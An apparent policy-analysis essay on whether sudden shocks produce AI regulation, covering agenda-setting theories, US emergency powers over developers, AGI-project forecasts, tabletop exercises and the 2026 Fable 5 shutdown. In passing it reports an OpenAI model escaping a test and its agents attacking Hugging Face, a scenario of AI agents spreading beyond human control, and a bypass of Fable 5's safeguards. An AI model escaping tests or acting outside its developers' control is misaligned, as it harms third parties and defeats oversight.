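The public stayed fairly calm after Sputnik. In one survey, only 13 percent of Americans thought the country had fallen dangerously behind. In 2026, however, voters seem to have been more worried about AI than the president was. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers.

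These questions measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. The exit poll also combined AI and data centers in one question, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. Many voters were probably angry about their bills, since a *New York Times* poll that autumn found 61 percent of likely voters against building data centers. People probably know more about AI than they knew about satellites in 1957, though having heard of ChatGPT is an easier test than being able to describe a satellite.

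Public worry after the Hugging Face breach led to no federal law in the fifteen weeks before the election, but it helped change who would control Congress. If that is typical, the timing of AI laws may depend more on the election calendar than on when the shock happens.

### Why some shocks change policy

Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how events turn into policy. John Kingdon's 1984 account divides policymaking into three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and whoever holds office. A policy window opens when the three come together, and "policy entrepreneurs", people who have been waiting with a proposal, try to push it through.

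Kingdon's streams can look different outside a democracy. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies his framework to the Gulf monarchies, where top-down programmes such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 largely take the place of party competition. China in 2016 was closer to the Gulf states in this respect. Once the leadership wanted an AI plan, no opposition party could stop it, and the ministries competed over who would run it.

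Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The last condition matters because officials then can't prepare a reassuring account before everyone else finds out. Birkland also found that events have more effect when organised experts are ready to use them. American earthquake specialists, for instance, achieved more after earthquakes than anyone did after hurricanes, which had no comparable group of advocates.

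The Hugging Face breach met only some of these conditions. It was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but its victim was a technology company that contained the attack and then praised OpenAI's cooperation. No town or identifiable group of ordinary people was harmed, so no one had an obvious grievance to bring to a member of Congress.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their theory of "punctuated equilibrium" holds that policy on most subjects barely changes for years because a small group of officials, companies and experts controls it. Then the public image of the subject changes, new people and institutions get involved, and policy shifts a great deal at once. *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament* (2016) found this pattern in what members talked about. Attention to a topic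 was fairly stable, with bursts that seemed to follow outside events. Some bursts were undramatic. Attention to fishing policy, for example, rose when the European Commission published its reform proposals, so governments can start a burst themselves.

Kingdon's theory is the most useful of the three for DeepSeek. In the problem stream, R1 and the market crash drew attention to a condition specialists already knew about, that Chinese developers were close behind American ones. Most officials settled on the simplest definition of the problem, that America might lose a race. They could instead have worried that criminals would remove R1's safeguards, since its weights were free to download, or concluded that controls on chip exports were failing or were pointless.

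The policy stream already contained proposals for that problem. Two months earlier, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that surpasses the best human minds. Companies wanted faster permits for data centers, and existing export controls were easy to tighten. There were also proposals for safety testing, some left over from Biden's order.

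The politics stream determined the choice between them. Trump had been in office for a week, had just cancelled the order, and had campaigned against regulation of this kind. Two weeks after the crash, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that restricting AI would mean paralysing a very promising technology. So a policy window opened for permits and competition with China, but not for safety rules. If the same model had appeared in the autumn of 2023, different measures might well have gone through.

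This account is persuasive, but it would be more so if it ruled out more outcomes, since one can nearly always find three streams after the fact and say that they met or didn't. It does at least give a testable reason for the delay in 2026. By September there was a recognised problem and several finished bills, and politics was the missing stream. If the new Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027 without a further shock, that will support Kingdon's theory. If nothing passes until something much worse happens, the size of the event probably matters more than the theory allows.

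There is some evidence that smaller events can also lead to regulation. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, told a conference in June 2026 that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". Timing, press coverage and the way shocks combine matter too. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) lists several earlier policy changes that followed high-profile incidents, including a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves and a law on the use of AI in job interviews. None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, and the laws were narrow enough to pass.

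### Leicht's argument against waiting for a wake-up call

Many people who work on AI policy have proposals that couldn't pass today and expect a shock to make them possible. Anton Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that this is a bad bet. Leicht compares them to the French defence planners of the 1930s, who took German rearmament as a wake-up call but prepared the wrong defence by finishing the Maginot Line, a row of fortifications that the German army went around.

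Leicht's first worry is that the shock may never come in a usable form. Safeguards stop most small misuses of AI, so the first attack to get through may come from a determined group and cause enormous harm. Before that there would only be near-misses, such as a test that catches a dangerous model before release, and these rarely make national headlines. Job losses might also build up so slowly that no single month's losses would be newsworthy.

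The events of 2026 count against part of Leicht's claim. The Hugging Face breach was a near-miss compared with the disasters people fear, and it made headlines for months. Mythos is a stronger counterexample, because officials acted on what the model might do before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. In both cases, though, the response was an executive order, an accord or an inquiry, which needs only a few alarmed people. The claim holds up better for laws, which need majorities, and so far no near-miss has led to a federal law.

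Leicht also argues that investigators may discover AI's role in a harm too late to influence the political response. After a cyberattack causes power cuts, it will be much later that people ask how the hackers got so good. By then, politicians will have passed rules on firewalls and moved on. Leicht notes that serious discussion of whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory began only years into the pandemic.

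This didn't happen in July. Hugging Face said from the start that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI identified them as its own about a week later, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the conditions were unusually good, because OpenAI's own security team had noticed something odd and the company chose to come forward. A criminal group using a stolen or freely available model would do neither. Even OpenAI added to its account over the following weeks, and the reports about the other websites came out only in September. Leicht's proposal to invest in tracing AI's role in attacks still looks sensible, and would cost little compared with most AI policy.

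Leicht expects developers to guard hardest against the worst dangers, so the first shock may also come from a less serious one, such as a faked video that starts a stock market panic. Press coverage depends partly on luck, and Leicht cites R1 as a marginal technical event that the media turned into a big one. The groups that lead on whichever issue gets the attention, perhaps trade unions if the issue is jobs, would then take over the debate from today's specialists.

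The record of 2026 is mixed on this. A model escaped from a test and attacked another company, which closely matches what safety researchers had been warning about. But voters acted on a different issue. At the ballot box they restricted data centers, which affect electricity and land but have little to do with whether a model obeys its developer. Limiting new data centers might slow AI down as a side effect, but it wouldn't have prevented the breach.

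Leicht's last point is that there may be only one chance, when a politician first calls the staff together late in the evening to ask what they think about AI. After that, people have taken positions and drafted laws, so a second shock changes less. The evidence mostly contradicts this. Many politicians first had that conversation in 2023, after ChatGPT, and American policy has changed direction since. In 2025 Congress considered overriding most state AI laws, but none of the three main bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. Some people have held to their positions. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, dismissed Coxon's warning as a media operation "designed to scare the public". But Sacks had no vote in Congress, and many of the members who would vote were about to leave.

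Laws are harder to change than opinions, and Europe has come closest to building Leicht's Maginot Line. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 with uses such as facial recognition in mind, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so it was unclear whether the Act applied.

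## What could a government do to AI developers in a hurry?

A government that wants to act on AI within days has to use powers it already holds. In the United States, those powers are much better suited to stopping a product than to running an industry. A cabinet secretary can cut off a model before a judge can review the order, but requiring every developer to get a licence, or taking over the companies, would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

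| Power | Who can use it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Hours |
| Emergency economic powers | President | Days |
| Pressure over contracts | Any agency that buys AI, above all the Pentagon | Days |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Defense secretary | Days to weeks |
| Defense Production Act order | President, or an agency acting for the president | Weeks |
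| Classification of research | President and security agencies | Weeks for government-funded work |
| Licensing law | Congress | Months to years |
| National project or public ownership | Congress and the president | Months to years |

### Powers that work within days

The fastest tool is a private letter from the Commerce Department. Under a 2018 law, the department can "inform" a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the company has to obey at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department sends these letters fairly regularly, for instance to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department doesn't publish them. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July 2026 that the department doesn't have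 to consult other agencies about them either.

Export law can also apply within the country, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in California. A letter forbidding access by foreign nationals can therefore cover a developer's own foreign engineers as well as its customers abroad. Few online services can check their users' nationality, so the developer may have to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic did so in June 2026 after receiving such a letter, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

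A court might well reject this use of the power. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also held that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued.

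These objections look strong, but a ruling could come long after the service was shut down. The power also falls hardest on the developers that are easiest to control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so the government can't recall it by sending a letter.

Emergency economic powers are broader on paper. Under a 1977 law, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes mostly from abroad, then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could cut a developer off from foreign investors or customers, but the law is poorly suited to restricting an American company that serves Americans. Judges have also limited the law. In 2020 a judge blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to take effect, partly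 because the law protects the exchange of information. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) connects that ruling to the "major questions doctrine", under which courts doubt that an ambiguous law gives an agency vast powers.

A government needs little legal authority to pressure a developer through contracts. An agency can demand new terms and take its business elsewhere if the developer refuses. In January 2026, for instance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts be changed within 180 days to allow "any lawful use". Courts seldom tell a government which supplier to choose, though a company can sue if officials are punishing it for its opinions. The developer's main protection is that it can give up the contract, but this works only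 if the government has no other way to hurt it.

Officials can also get results from a power without using it. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who wrote that the availability of a potential power is sometimes enough leverage. The review of new models before release worked this way in the summer of 2026. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no legal basis for it, only government pressure and the developers' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. When companies comply instead of suing, a legally doubtful power can last for years without a court ruling on it.

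### Powers that take weeks

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives the president three main kinds of power over a developer:

- Information. The government can make companies report on their work. Biden used this part of the Act in 2023 to get safety test results.
- Priority. The government can go to the front of the queue for a product that the company already sells. Agencies do this regularly, and nobody seriously disputes it.
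- Compulsion. The government can make a company accept a contract, and can control how it distributes its goods and services. During the Korean War, officials rationed aluminium and copper this way, but they have barely used the power to allocate goods since.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act can force a company to make something new. Rozenshtein considers two demands the Pentagon might have made when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026. One was to supply its model without the contract terms that banned its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while the company could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language slightly favours the government.

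The other demand was to retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the demand also raises a free-speech question, since training might count as an editorial choice. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to allow. The FBI was relying on a weaker law, so the precedent isn't decisive. Because refusal is a crime, a developer that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days.

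The government might even use the Act to stop private AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Read literally, the Act seems to allow this, but whether it is feasible is disputed.

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government take a company's property, a power that Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the Act needs regular renewal and lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably place new orders under old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress last extended the Act in a stopgap budget law that runs to 11 December 2026, according to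 The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to renew the Act for five years. If Congress misses a renewal deadline, a shock could come while the government's best-known emergency power over industry is not in force.

Even cooperative uses of the Defense Production Act can be slow. One section lets companies agree on joint plans for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, but CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that a Pentagon official had been working on the agreement since about September.

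A supply-chain-risk designation keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems, on the ground that an enemy might sabotage its products. It can hurt a developer well beyond its own contracts, because defence contractors may have to stop using its models too. The Pentagon usually reserves the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, but in early 2026 it applied the label to Anthropic. Lawfare argued that this went beyond the statute and that the required findings didn't hold up. Anthropic's case was still in court that summer. As Rozenshtein notes, the designation is also hard to reconcile with a Defense Production Act order, because the government would have to tell a judge both that the company is a danger to the armed forces and that they can't do without it.

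The government can easily classify research it paid for, but classifying private research is much harder. The Atomic Energy Act makes sensitive nuclear data secret from the moment someone produces it, but there is no equivalent law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would treat such a law as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that these bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Research inside a company might get less protection than research at a university. In the 1990s, a federal court ruled that export licensing restrained the speech of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

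Voluntary secrecy could be quicker. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940, physicists in the United States held back several papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

### Measures that need Congress

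The president can't create a compulsory licensing system for AI without Congress. After Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. If Congress passed a licensing system, Mark and Scher think it would probably survive in court, because developers could challenge decisions through an orderly procedure. They worry more that agencies would write the detailed rules too slowly to keep up with AI. It's also unclear whether model weights count as speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

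An informal system can avoid these difficulties. Under the June order, developers "voluntarily" show the government their most advanced models up to thirty days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Under de facto licensing, a developer needs official consent even though no law requires it. Such a system is faster to set up than a statute and much harder to challenge, but it also leaves basic matters unclear. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covered.

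Public ownership would be harder still. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and frontier developers are among the most valuable companies in the world.

The US government also has quicker ways to take control of a company or a stake in it. In September 2008 it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac over a weekend, using a law Congress had passed weeks earlier. In August 2025 it agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants the company was already expecting. A developer that needs money, permits or government business might accept a similar deal.

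### China, the European Union and Britain

China can probably move fastest. Companies there already have to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, so officials don't need to create a licensing system in a crisis. They can also act against a large company with little fear that a court will stop them. In July 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service DiDi four days after its shares began trading in New York.

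Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it has to build a case first, and developers can appeal to the EU's courts. National regulators are sometimes quicker. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

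Britain has no general AI law, but a government with a majority can usually pass one quickly. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day giving ministers power to direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces. British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. In practice, the government's power is limited because most frontier developers are American. Britain or the EU can shut a model out of its own market, but neither can easily change how a company in San Francisco trains it.

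### Will control come all at once?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of sudden government action on AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His model was the US response to Covid-19. In late February 2020, almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than a tenth of national income.

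In this forecast, AI companies' revenues and their models' abilities grow until most experts agree that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations follow, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies might add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns sombre. The companies then "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress pays trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

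Aschenbrenner didn't insist on literal nationalisation. He suggested the companies might instead work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, through a joint venture with the government.

Other forecasters expected soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control without state ownership. They thought a takeover would be too expensive and might destroy the competition that had put American companies ahead. In their view, the government could get most of what it wanted by adding separate measures as its worries grew, such as inspections, security clearances for researchers, limits on customers, approval of large training runs or seats on company boards.

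By December 2026 the second forecast had done better. The government had reviewed models before release, influenced who could use them, and told developers to hire outside safety auditors. It hadn't merged the companies or moved their researchers to a secure site, and Congress hadn't appropriated trillions. But soft nationalisation is also easier to forecast correctly, because it covers so many measures that almost any government involvement fits the forecast. The government has also loosened its control at times. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after nineteen days, though it got promises of cooperation in return.

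Aschenbrenner was right about some of the causes. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems by themselves in July 2026, and officials did become more worried. But he did not foresee that a president could hear warnings of human extinction and still say he had no concerns. The pandemic was also unusually effective at prompting action because people were dying every day and hospitals were filling up, while the AI incidents of 2026 had no comparable toll.

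The forecast still has time to come true, and the historical example it uses started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for research. The full programme began only in December 1941. If AI follows that pattern, the measures of 2026 could be a similarly small first step.

### Would an AI Manhattan Project work?

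Aschenbrenner argues for a central project on the grounds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a decisive weapon. He writes, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." A private company probably couldn't stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. Its chief executive would also hold a power that democracies normally give to elected governments. And competing companies would find it hard to delay a risky training run by three months, even if all of them wanted to.

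Preventing theft is probably the strongest argument for a central project, but centralizing wouldn't automatically achieve it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which followed a year of research into how to secure such a project, states that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If so, a project that hired the same researchers in a hurry would bring in the same spies. Vetting the researchers properly would take time that a government acting after a shock wouldn't have.

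The need for funding isn't a strong reason for a government project either. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of US output, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares this with the yearly investment planned for Stargate, a single private data-center project. Companies are already spending on that scale for AI, whereas in the 1940s only the government could pay for the bomb.

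The nuclear comparison may also mislead about what kind of technology AI is. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks whether AGI is more like one secret weapon or more like a general input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and data. Most military technology is built from general inputs, and armies keep the design of a fighter jet secret without controlling every company that makes computers or aluminium. If AI is similar, the state can build secret military systems on top of commercial models and leave the rest of the industry alone. Whether it is similar depends largely on whether the most dangerous abilities come from the general model or from what people add to it. A general model that can find unknown software flaws by itself, as officials feared Mythos could, makes Aschenbrenner's view more plausible.

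In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies, already common in government, are steering AI policy off course. In 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But an AI model can be released for anyone to use and improve, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent. Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. This is an argument against private control, but also against a central government project, which could move the decision from several executives to one president.

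Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government AI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one should exist. The main worry is that officials would start the project to beat China and then be unable to stop, even after learning that nobody could control the system they were building. Technical staff would see the warning signs first, so the proposals include regular reports to the leadership and a protected way for staff to dissent. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each new model.

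An American system for urgent intelligence, begun in 1959, is a precedent for fast warnings. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposals come from interviews with experts, and nobody has tried them on a real project. A government in a rush could also easily drop them. A board with powers from Congress needs a law, and a president who had just decided to race might not want to wait for one.

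### What officials did in rehearsals

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest published series of exercises on AI emergencies. By late 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. In each two-hour session, typically ten to sixteen people play the president's senior security advisers. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

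*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four game sessions about a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, in which 26 people die in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who did it. A week later the players learn that AI agents are acting without human control and spreading around the world.

The players' choices depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If nobody controlled the agents, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive measures, which is worrying because it suggests officials may not be careful when they know little.

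The players also found that they had few practical tools. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. They had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first. Because most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, the players expected to need the developers' help.

Responses varied in the other American scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players often wanted to invest money, relax energy rules and give developers access to secret data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were ready to bypass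 normal government procedures, while those who worried more about safety preferred an understanding with China.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 people. The players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. They most wanted better detection of outbreaks, which is unrelated to regulating developers.

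Acting against a developer can be harder when the government has backed it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The players couldn't assess the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They also lost time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Then a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities, and pressure on the first company was no longer much use.

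Exercises like these are more useful for finding gaps than for predicting what governments will do. RAND chose the crises, and its staff prepared the options the players discussed. In the four cyberattack sessions, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and most of the others were analysts. No player faced pressure from voters, company lobbyists or a president with a fixed opinion.

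Smith and colleagues say that American policy on AGI will more likely develop through crises than through rules made in advance, which is close to the first premise of the argument for preparing early. But that was an assumption behind the exercises, so their results aren't evidence for it. The better evidence for preparing early is that players on both sides of the Atlantic had no way to judge a dangerous model without relying on the company that made it, and none of the fast legal powers would have given them one.

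## What happened when the US government intervened suddenly in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline three days after their launch. Two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back a new model. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of the Sputnik-like scenario. Officials acted fast, explained little and used powers Congress had created for other purposes. But Congress passed no law, no national project followed, and Anthropic's models were back online within three weeks.

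### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's trouble with the government began with a contract dispute, before the company unveiled Mythos. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. Trump instead ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

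OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge later concluded that the supply-chain designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, but the government kept defending it in court.

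An argument about contract terms set this off, not an accident or a breakthrough, and the Pentagon used a national security power to try to win it. The dispute mattered for the rest of the year mainly because it left so much ill feeling that outsiders couldn't be sure why a different department acted against Anthropic in June.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview and reported that this version could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Vulnerabilities are mistakes in a program that let an attacker in. Hospitals and banks could use such a model to find and fix their own mistakes, but criminals could use it to shut down a hospital or freeze a payment network. Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction on Mythos. It argued that the model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations for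 defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. From about late April, the company worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the security agencies on what became an executive order.

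The order took about eight weeks, which is fast for a government but not a panicked response. Officials spent part of that time arguing over how strict it should be. An earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model, and Trump dropped it because he feared it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait, then stopped objecting when the period fell to 30 days. Politico had already published a nearly identical draft on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

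Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review of new models in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
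2. A developer can volunteer such a model before release and give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. It also notes that the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model to themselves, so in principle the public might never get it. The order doesn't define what counts as a trusted partner.

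The order also came with no new money, and developers could decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The federal cybersecurity agency, which was supposed to help run the tests, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

In a memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told the security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Within four days, the government had both a mobilising and a restricting policy on the same models, though both were mild.

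### The shutdown of Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards blocked dangerous hacking requests and, as many users complained, some harmless ones. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards.

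Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers who had built Fable into their software had the tedious task of finding every tool that called it, because some tools switched to the newest model automatically.

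The Commerce Department took the action, although it wasn't one of the three departments in charge of the new review. The order signed ten days earlier gave it only a consulting role, and the classified test didn't exist yet. But Commerce had a power that could take effect the same evening. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter and almost immediately became the central figure in AI policy. Axios reported that the dispute also worsened a quarrel between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over who should lead the response.

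### Who was right about the bypass?

Officials blamed Anthropic for refusing to cooperate. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The official said the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On this account, the government made a reasonable request and used compulsion only when the company refused.

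Anthropic gave its account the same night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that if the government treated every such finding this way, nobody could release a frontier model again. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". The statement did not mention a request to pause.

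Anthropic has the better case on the bypass itself. It later tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one instance Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. But *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend. Still, the government had the same report and could easily have checked. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

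But the official who spoke to Axios seems to have been worried about something larger. A model that was extremely good at hacking was on sale to the public, and only its safeguards protected against misuse. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a general way to defeat such safeguards. A cautious official could reasonably see a small failure as a warning and want more time.

But that was a reason to object before the launch, when the government was already helping to test Fable. It also doesn't explain why the letter was so vague. And federal computer systems can hardly have become much safer in the nineteen days Fable was offline. It is hard to judge how reasonable the request was without knowing when officials first made it and how long a pause they wanted.

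### Was it political?

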